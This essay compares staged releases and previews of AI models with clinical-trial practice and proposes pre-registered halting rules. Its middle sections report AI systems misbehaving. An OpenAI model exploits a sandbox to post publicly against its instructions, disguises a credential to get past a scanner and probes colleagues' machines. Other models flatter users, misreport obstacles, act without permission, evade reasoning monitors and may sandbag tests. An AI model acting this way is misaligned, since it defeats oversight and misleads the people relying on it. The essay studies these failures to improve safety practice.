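OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generated text. It worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, so in February it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

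Anyone could download each version as soon as it came out, so each step released a larger model to the same public group. In a clinical trial, this would be closer to raising everyone's dose than to adding patients. OpenAI shared the larger versions early with selected research partners, though, who studied, among other things, how convincing people found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That finding deserves some caution, because the company couldn't see what people did with copies on their own computers.

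The staging also depended on nobody else having the full model. In August 2019, six months into OpenAI's nine-month delay, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of it, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's website, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. As a model becomes more open, more outsiders can study it and control over it is less concentrated, but its developer finds misuse harder to prevent. A developer can leave a model at any of these levels permanently, whereas a successful drug passes through the trial phases in order.

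In late 2026, developers that stage a release mostly keep the model on their own servers and give more people access over time. This lets them watch for misuse and cut off access, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2. They can also widen access very quickly. Select cyber defence companies got Gemini 4 Carbon in late October. About two weeks later, Google opened it to businesses, developers and subscribers to its $100-a-month plan, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) dates the wider release to 10 November.

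Google had already said in October that everyone else would get Carbon soon. A drug sponsor also plans Phase III while Phase II is running, so planning ahead doesn't prove that the preview had no influence. But two weeks is a short time to notice slow harms. In a 1993 American trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, 15 patients were due to take it for 24 weeks. In the 13th week one developed liver failure. Doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but seven patients suffered severe liver damage and five died. Shorter trials, of up to four weeks, had given no clear warning. AI harms may show up sooner, since a model can run thousands of tasks in a day, but a hidden flaw in a customer's code or a slow change in how people rely on the model could take much longer than two weeks to notice.

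### Why open weights end the widening

Any release staged by user requires the developer to be able to refuse people access. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer do this. Anyone can download the model, copy it, and run it where the developer can't see it, and skilled users can remove the safeguards by training it further. The group exposed grows from selected users to anyone with suitable computers, and the developer can't shrink it again. Drugs are easier to withdraw, because a recall stops the supply and patients eventually run out of pills.

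Once the developer publishes the weights, it also can't count most of the tasks people run or how many go wrong, so it lacks both numbers that the rule of three needs. Outside researchers can examine the model much more closely than before and may find flaws that a closed preview would have missed. But the developer can only fix those flaws in the next version, and people can keep using the old one.

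Open models also affect staged releases of closed models. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint has some force, at least where the open models are nearly as capable, because restricting a closed model then slows the defenders who follow the rules and does little to stop attackers. If the closed model is far ahead, the restriction still delays attackers' access to comparable capabilities.

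A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still release it in stages. It can run the model on its own servers first, widen access gradually, and publish the weights only if the results are good, or it can start with smaller versions, as OpenAI did. These stages can reveal accidents and unexpected abilities, but they are a weak guide to misuse, because preview users have the safeguards in place and people who download the model can remove them. Testing what the model can do after a determined attempt to remove its safeguards matters more, and the developer has to do that before the first download.

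## What limited previews and early access have revealed

An early release stage is useful to the extent that it reveals problems the developer's own tests missed. Two have clearly done this, one at Microsoft in 2023 and one at OpenAI in 2026. In both cases, the problems came from how long the model ran.

### Failures that took time to appear

Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, and Microsoft admitted people from a waiting list that more than a million joined in two days. After the first week, Microsoft said it had testers in 169 countries and that 71% of their ratings of the chatbot's answers were positive. It also said that the chatbot could repeat itself in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft hadn't intended.

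During its limited preview in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a student who had published its confidential instructions. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It raised the limits to six and 60 a few days later and kept raising them over the following months. The limits resembled a maximum dose in a clinical trial, because Microsoft knew that longer conversations caused more trouble and could cap their length before it understood why.

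Microsoft's chief technology officer told Roose that the company could never have discovered such things in the lab. This is partly convincing, because few testers would think to chat with a search engine for two hours. But Microsoft had already been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India, and in November 2022 a user complained on one of its support forums that Sydney was rude. Staff in a drug trial would have had to record a complaint like that and follow it up.

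In July, OpenAI described two of the incidents that led it to pause internal use of a long-running model. In one, staff had told the model to post its results from a public programming benchmark only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions asked for entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post there. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

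In the other incident, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. After a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its login credential and wrote in its comments that it did so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's tests had missed this kind of behaviour partly because they were designed for shorter tasks. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something it shouldn't at each step, and the steps are independent, a 20-step test would catch it about 2% of the time, but a 1,000-step job would include at least one such action about 63% of the time. The real problem was worse because the model kept looking for another way after a control stopped it. Many of the controls also checked each action separately, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that added up to something no one would have approved.

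Before it restored access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. In one of the missed cases, which some outsiders might rate as more severe, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines for no good reason.

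OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards over the next several weeks. This is the clearest published case in which an early stage revealed a problem and the developer made changes and checked them before use resumed. But OpenAI did not publish how many employees took part, how many incidents there were or how long the pause lasted.

### What Glasswing's partners found

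Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos has produced far more numbers, but most of them describe flaws in other organisations' software rather than the model's own behaviour. Willison (2026) explained on 7 April, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that Anthropic judged the model so good at cybersecurity research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview only to the launch partners of a programme called Project Glasswing and over 40 additional organisations.

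Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. This suggests that the newer model is better at finding vulnerabilities, but the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have searched one harder than the other.

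Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reported the results in much more detail.

| Serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at six independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated as serious | 1,094 |
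| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

This resembles trial reporting, because readers can see how many cases drop out at each step and calculate that the model was right about both the flaw and its seriousness in 62% of the checked cases. Anthropic applied that rate to the whole set and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate assumes that the unchecked cases are like the checked ones, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which to check first.

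In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized the low number of fixes, found something "fishy" in the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had explained that it was withholding details because software companies usually wait 90 days before publishing a new flaw, so that users can install a fix before attackers learn about it. It had also said that the number of fixes was low because many of its own reports were recent, some fixes happen without an announcement, and volunteer maintainers were so overloaded that a few had asked Anthropic to slow down.

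These explanations are plausible, but outsiders couldn't check them at the time. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and his claim is equally hard to check without the details. For a while, partners couldn't help resolve this because they had signed confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that partners had originally asked for these agreements and that Anthropic loosened them in May.

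Glasswing's most useful finding may have been Anthropic's conclusion that people could no longer check, report and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. This is a real result of an early stage, although it concerns the world the product was entering rather than the product's safety.

### From Mythos Preview to a public model

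The findings seem to have influenced the public release mainly by confirming how dangerous the model could be without safeguards. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries and repeated that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough. The whole sequence took nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted how quickly the company had moved from a handful of users to everyone.

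Anthropic didn't explain why its judgement changed within a week, which is a surprisingly short time. But it had been working on safeguards for months, and in the month before launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers assigned to them, so the work may have been nearly finished by the time of the 2 June statement.

Fable 5 came with new classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, an older model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to help detect attacks. Both changes fit what the preview had shown about the model's abilities, but Anthropic did not attribute either to a particular partner's report.

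Other customers had early access to Fable 5 itself, and Anthropic published a selection of their comments. The payments company Stripe said the model had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months. The results Anthropic quoted were about how well the model worked, and the company did not say how many tasks went wrong.

### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

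In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), OpenAI said it wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. It planned to use their feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks and delays before the wider release. OpenAI limited the first group at the US government's request, so it did not design the preview purely as a test.

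Only organisations that OpenAI invited could join the GPT-5.6 preview, and they sent product feedback through their account representatives, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. OpenAI didn't say how many organisations took part. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* relayed a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service, so the total may have been higher. The preview lasted 13 days, until the public release, which Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* dates to 9 July.

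OpenAI appears to have published nothing about what the preview found. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on the preview's first day, too early to contain results. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the public release, has sections on internal tests, outside testers and simulated use, but none on the preview. OpenAI did mention that ChatGPT and Codex users could easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model. That may have been a response to partners' complaints, but OpenAI didn't say so. It also didn't say how often the safeguards had blocked legitimate work, which was half of the question it had posed.

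Twenty partners could not have revealed much about rare accidents anyway. Because of the design effect, a fixed group's work can never provide more information than a number of independent tasks equal to the number of partners divided by r, which measures how alike one partner's tasks are. If r is 0.01, 20 partners provide at most as much information as 2,000 independent tasks, however much they use the model. By the rule of three, a preview of that size with no serious events couldn't rule out a rate of one in 670 tasks. The partners would have noticed a common problem within days, such as safeguards blocking one legitimate request in 20, so the silence about common problems is harder to excuse.

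### What the previews missed

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. By 12 June, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, which led to the model's suspension until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

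Before release, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, and had found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had made some progress towards one in a short trial. The Amazon method was much narrower than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code, so it judged the breach to be minor. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but it tested other developers' models as well as its own.

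That comparison also partly supports Schneier, since for at least these flaws Mythos-level ability made no difference.

Nine weeks of Glasswing would probably not have exposed the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. The partners were defenders using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software, and Anthropic built Fable 5's new classifiers to stop the public from doing much the same thing. Amazon, a Glasswing partner, was capable of finding the weakness but did not have those classifiers to test during the preview.

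Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It fixed the problem after release, but it could have collected the evidence beforehand by giving partners like Amazon the version with safeguards and asking them to try to bypass them.

A preview can also miss a flaw that early users enjoy, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered people.

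### How trials keep their records

A trial's protocol, the plan researchers write before it starts, sets out what they will record and when. Staff record every adverse event, meaning any unwanted medical event after someone takes the drug, even if the doctor thinks the drug didn't cause it. An event is serious if it is fatal or life-threatening, puts the person in hospital, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect, and the doctor must generally report it to the sponsor immediately. In the United States, if a serious event was unexpected and the drug may have caused it, the sponsor must then report it to the FDA within 15 days, or within seven if it was fatal or life-threatening.

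Recording events regardless of cause matters because doctors can easily explain away a single case. After the fialuridine deaths in 1993, an FDA task force reviewed earlier trials of the drug and found illnesses and deaths that doctors had blamed on other causes but that the drug may have caused. A comparison group makes such patterns easier to see. If 12 people in 1,000 have liver trouble on the drug and three in 1,000 on the placebo, researchers can suspect the drug without working out the cause of each case.

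Published trial reports also normally account for everyone who joined, showing how many people took each treatment, how many dropped out and how many the final analysis included. If a report left out the dropouts, a drug that made people too ill to continue could look safe.

The public record of clinical trials is incomplete. US law requires sponsors to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, but not those of Phase I trials. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in the *Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted only 41% of the required results within the one-year deadline. The FDA still receives the safety data from trials conducted under an investigational new drug application (IND), including data that are never made public.

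The early stages of AI models look thin beside this.

| What a trial records | Glasswing updates, May and June 2026 | GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI's long-horizon model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | About 50, then 150 more | Not given by OpenAI | Not given |
| Length | Nine weeks before the public release | 13 days | Not given |
| Amount of use | Not given for partners | Not given | Not given |
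| Unwanted events | Not covered | Nothing published | Selected examples |
| Comparison | Some partners' results with older models | None published | Replay of a few earlier cases |
| Changes linked to findings | None | None | Several |

OpenAI's account of its long-horizon model is the most candid about failures. The company didn't have to publish it, and a competitor that stayed silent would look safer. But OpenAI chose the examples, so readers can't tell whether they were the worst incidents, the most typical or the easiest to explain.

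### What would make a preview count as evidence

A useful record would give the number of partners, the kind of work they do, and how many tasks each one ran, because the rule of three and the design effect depend on these figures. It also needs to identify the model version and the safeguards that were switched on.

The developer would have to decide before the preview what counts as a serious event, such as deleting data without permission or bypassing a security control. It would then have to look for these events by reading a random sample of the model's work or running a monitor over all of it, because people report only a fraction of what goes wrong. Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on voluntary reports of side effects, but Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that typically about 94% of side effects went unreported. Feedback through an account representative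 probably has a similar weakness, especially for errors the customer hasn't noticed.

OpenAI already has a way to supply a comparison group. Before it released GPT-5.6, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had both models write the last reply again, and used an automatic grader to count the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. GPT-5.6 produced forbidden sexual content in about 0.07% of replies, compared with 0.05% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI checked the method against GPT-5.5's real traffic, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2.

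Simulating a new model's responses to past conversations gives better evidence about everyday use than anything published from the preview, since the sample is large and each result comes with a rate. But simulation can only replay conversations people had with the older model, so it would not have revealed what happens when users talk to a new chatbot for two hours if nobody had done that before. Previews are better suited to finding new behaviour of that kind, and simulation can then estimate how common the known failures are.

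The record would also have to link each change to the event that prompted it and include a new test done after the change. OpenAI did a version of this for its long-horizon model. Publishing the figures whatever the outcome also matters, because a developer that reports only its successful previews makes previews in general look more reliable than they are.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, since partners' work is confidential and a detailed description of a weakness can help attackers until someone fixes it. These reasons don't apply to counts. Anthropic published the total number of vulnerabilities whose details it was withholding, and it could also publish the number of the model's own failures.

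Keeping the raw data is harder. Anthropic retains traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, which gives it material for a proper record, but then deletes almost all of it to protect customers' privacy. US drug sponsors must keep their trial records for two years after a drug's approval. If a preview partner discovers in its third month that the model damaged its data in the first week, the evidence may already have been deleted.

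## Release criteria fixed in advance

A developer with a complete record of a preview's failures would still have to decide how many are too many. Drug trial researchers make that kind of decision before they treat the first patient, because people find it hard to judge results impartially once they have a stake in them.

### Why trials fix their rules first

A trial's protocol names a primary outcome, the result that decides whether the trial succeeded. It also sets out how staff will measure that outcome, how many patients they need and how they will analyse the data. Sponsors register the trial by posting a summary of the plan on a public site such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that sponsors did not register before enrolling the first patient. A sponsor can still amend the plan, but the site keeps every dated version, so readers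 can compare the published paper with the original.

Without a fixed plan, a company can report whichever outcome looks best. Suppose researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking positive by luck. The chance that at least one looks positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Readers who see only the positive results will think the drug works.

The protocol for Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, named two main outcomes, and the drug beat the placebo on neither. The 2001 paper emphasised other measures on which the drug did better and called it effective. A 2015 reanalysis by independent researchers found no benefit and more suicidal behaviour among patients on the drug.

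Registration hasn't ended outcome switching. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered plans or protocols and found only nine that reported their outcomes correctly. The others left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. But registration made the switching visible, and it may also have reduced the share of trials that report a benefit. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of those published before 2000, when registration began, 17 of 30 found a benefit, compared with two of 25 afterwards. Other things also changed over that period, including the quality of ordinary care, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

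### A stopping rule for a small trial

Many trials also have a go/no-go criterion, the result a drug needs in order to advance. The statistician Richard Simon published a widely used version for Phase II cancer trials in 1989. It has two stages, so researchers can abandon a poor drug before giving it to many patients.

Suppose a drug that shrinks tumours in 10% of patients isn't worth pursuing, but one that does so in 30% is. Researchers treat 10 patients first. If at most one responds, they stop. Otherwise they treat 19 more, and the drug advances only if at least six of the 29 respond.

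If the true response rate is 10%, the chance that none of the first 10 patients responds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The trial stops early in either case, which happens about 74% of the time. Otherwise it enrolls 19 more patients, so it treats 10 + 0.26 × 19, or about 15, patients on average. A single-stage trial with similar error rates needs 25.

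The poor drug has about a 5% chance of advancing. The good drug advances about 80% of the time and fails at the first stage 15% of the time. Simon chose 10 and 29 because, among two-stage designs that keep the error rates within 5% and 20%, this one exposes the fewest patients on average to a drug that doesn't work. Researchers using the design must decide in advance how often they are willing to advance a poor drug or reject a good one.

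Regulators don't normally require a sponsor to follow its own Phase II rule. But a sponsor that moves a failed drug into Phase III must still satisfy the FDA afterward. It can ask the agency to agree in writing to the Phase III design before the trial starts. Protocol changes generally have to go to the FDA and the ethics review board before they take effect.

### A halting rule for an AI preview

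A developer could write a similar rule for a limited preview of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer. The developer might count scope violations, which are actions the user neither asked for nor allowed. Suppose the developer could accept violations in one run in 1,000 but not in one run in 100.

Reviewers would read 300 randomly chosen runs. If three or more contained a violation, the developer would halt the preview. Otherwise, reviewers would read 500 more, and the developer would widen access only if they had found at most three violations in all 800.

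| True rate of violations | Chance of halting after 300 runs | Chance of widening after 800 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Less than 1% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 19% | 42% |
| 1% | 58% | 4% |

The rule separates good models from bad ones well, but a model with a rate of 0.5% passes nearly half the time. Reading more runs would narrow the range of rates at which the outcome is this uncertain. The runs should come from many customers, because runs from the same customer tend to be alike and so each adds less information (the design effect).

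The developer would have to settle several details before the preview. An attempted violation should count even if a safeguard blocked it, since the rule is meant to measure the model's behaviour. A severe event, such as breaking into another company's system, should halt the preview whatever the count. If the developer changes the model or its instructions during the preview, the count should start again. Reviewers should judge the totals only at the two planned points, because checking the data more often changes the error rates.

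These limits are only illustrative. At 10 million tasks a day, a 0.1% violation rate would mean 10,000 violations a day. That might be tolerable for trivial violations, such as editing the wrong file, but not for deleting a customer's data. A developer would need a separate, much stricter limit for serious violations and a far larger sample to test it.

### Thresholds in AI safety frameworks

AI developers fix some criteria in advance, mostly about what a model can do. Their safety frameworks describe dangerous capability levels and the protections each level requires. According to METR, the frameworks also set conditions for halting development or release when protections are inadequate, and allow for later updates.

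The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For example, a model's biological and chemical ability is High if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model even during development. It must stop developing a Critical model if it has not yet specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

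GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which the Critical rule applied. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, says that Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model the same day, having concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

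OpenAI's actual release criterion has no number attached. OpenAI does set scores in advance for its automated capability tests, but those scores only indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group then makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment", and also chooses a target for how well each safeguard must work. The equivalent in drug trials would be to decide beforehand which drugs are strong enough to need close monitoring, but let the sponsor decide afterwards whether the side effects were acceptable.

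The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Even with these conditions, the standard depends partly on what other companies do.

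California law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. But each developer still writes its own standard, so the California law does more to stop a company from quietly breaking its rules than to stop it from adopting weak ones.

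### Safety cases before large training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these would be safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power, although OpenAI conceded that matching that rigour is difficult because each new level of AI ability brings previously unseen behaviour.

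*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the review is supposed to work. The team that wants to train the model writes the case for doing so. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, to which the training team must respond. The research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

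The automatic pause comes closest to a trial's stopping rule because it takes effect without anyone deciding that the alert is serious. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also wants developers to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment.

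In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that full adoption would be far better than current practice but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried, among other things, that a list of known risks would miss unknown ones. He also wanted OpenAI to treat an attempted escape or deception as an incident even if a control stopped it or the model gave up. That seems right for any rule that counts incidents, since otherwise a model could repeatedly try to misbehave and keep a clean record until it succeeded.

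### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

A developer can weaken its own rule when the rule becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Under a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause on its own unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports.

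Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that the science of testing was less clear than it had hoped. Tests could show that a model was near a threshold but not whether it had crossed it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, understood the reasons but warned that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

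The argument about competitors has no good counterpart in medicine. Abandoning a dangerous drug protects patients from that drug, but when one AI developer pauses, people still face the risks from other developers' models. However, this was already true in 2023, and a promise to pause was mainly useful for when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage.

Anthropic announced and explained the change, so it was more like amending a trial protocol than secretly switching outcomes. But an amendment is less convincing when the original rule is about to constrain the company that wrote it. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter level of protection to a model, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement at that level to exclude some threats from its own employees. Both changes may have been sensible, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company changed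 a rule because it had learned something or because it was under pressure. This is why trial amendments have to go through someone other than the sponsor.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

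OpenAI later explained that the update had done well on its automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version while others kept the old one. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the automated and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, and admitted that this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even though avoiding it was already part of the company's published guidelines for model behaviour. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because people who enjoy flattery tend to prefer a model that flatters them.

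Fixing a criterion in advance doesn't help much if it is the wrong criterion. Medicine has made this mistake with outcomes that are easy to measure. Doctors once gave some patients who had survived heart attacks drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but in a large trial of two of them, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

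OpenAI then said it was changing its rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. The change did not let judgement override a failed test. OpenAI also said it would add an optional early testing phase for some users and give more weight to hands-on checks. Clinical trials similarly combine fixed criteria with open-ended judgement, since a drug must pass its preset test to advance but an unexpected harm can still stop it.

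### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2

OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had got worse in two ways. It was more deceptive about which actions it had or hadn't taken. It also pushed ahead without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

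Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which appears to cover this failure. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had also found the model less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which requests it refuses.

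| Release decision | Published criterion | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Behaviour guidelines against flattery, with no release test | Good ratings, but some uneasy expert testers | Released, then withdrawn |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Safeguards for Critical cyber ability must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | OpenAI judged that they did | Released, with limits on advanced cyber use |
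| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and unreliability can block a launch, with no stated limit | Worse than GPT-6 Astra on deception and staying in scope | Held back |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Same two rules as for the September models | Similar on most alignment tests, worse at reporting obstacles | Released |

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the rule it adopted after the GPT-4o episode, and suggests that the rule has some force, since holding back a flagship model is expensive. OpenAI said in November that it did so to meet its safety standards. But GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 both did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some measure of honesty about their own work, and OpenAI appears to have published no limit that GPT-6.1 exceeded and GPT-6.2 met. The difference between the two may well have been large, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell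 whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both.

The change in tests makes the comparison harder. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some alignment evaluations, and it added the model's results on the new versions. Rerunning this older model was right because it gives later models a fair baseline.

A fixed limit would also depend on the model not deliberately underperforming on tests. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some biology tests because it recognised them. It scored slightly below GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's basic biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The evaluators used different tests, which could also explain the discrepancy. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are to use a cautious upper estimate of what a model can do if they can't overcome such underperformance.

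### Shared thresholds and a public register

OpenAI proposed that all AI developers have to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a capability threshold agreed in advance, in a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

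OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

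A register would deal with part of this problem. Hill's one-page proposal *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov". Organisations would register each new AI product or major update and assess its psychological, ethical and social effects before release. The tests could be small pilots, simulations or longer studies instead of full trials. High-risk systems would have to meet preset safety and trust thresholds before deployment. This goes further than ClinicalTrials.gov, which publishes plans and results but does not approve anything.

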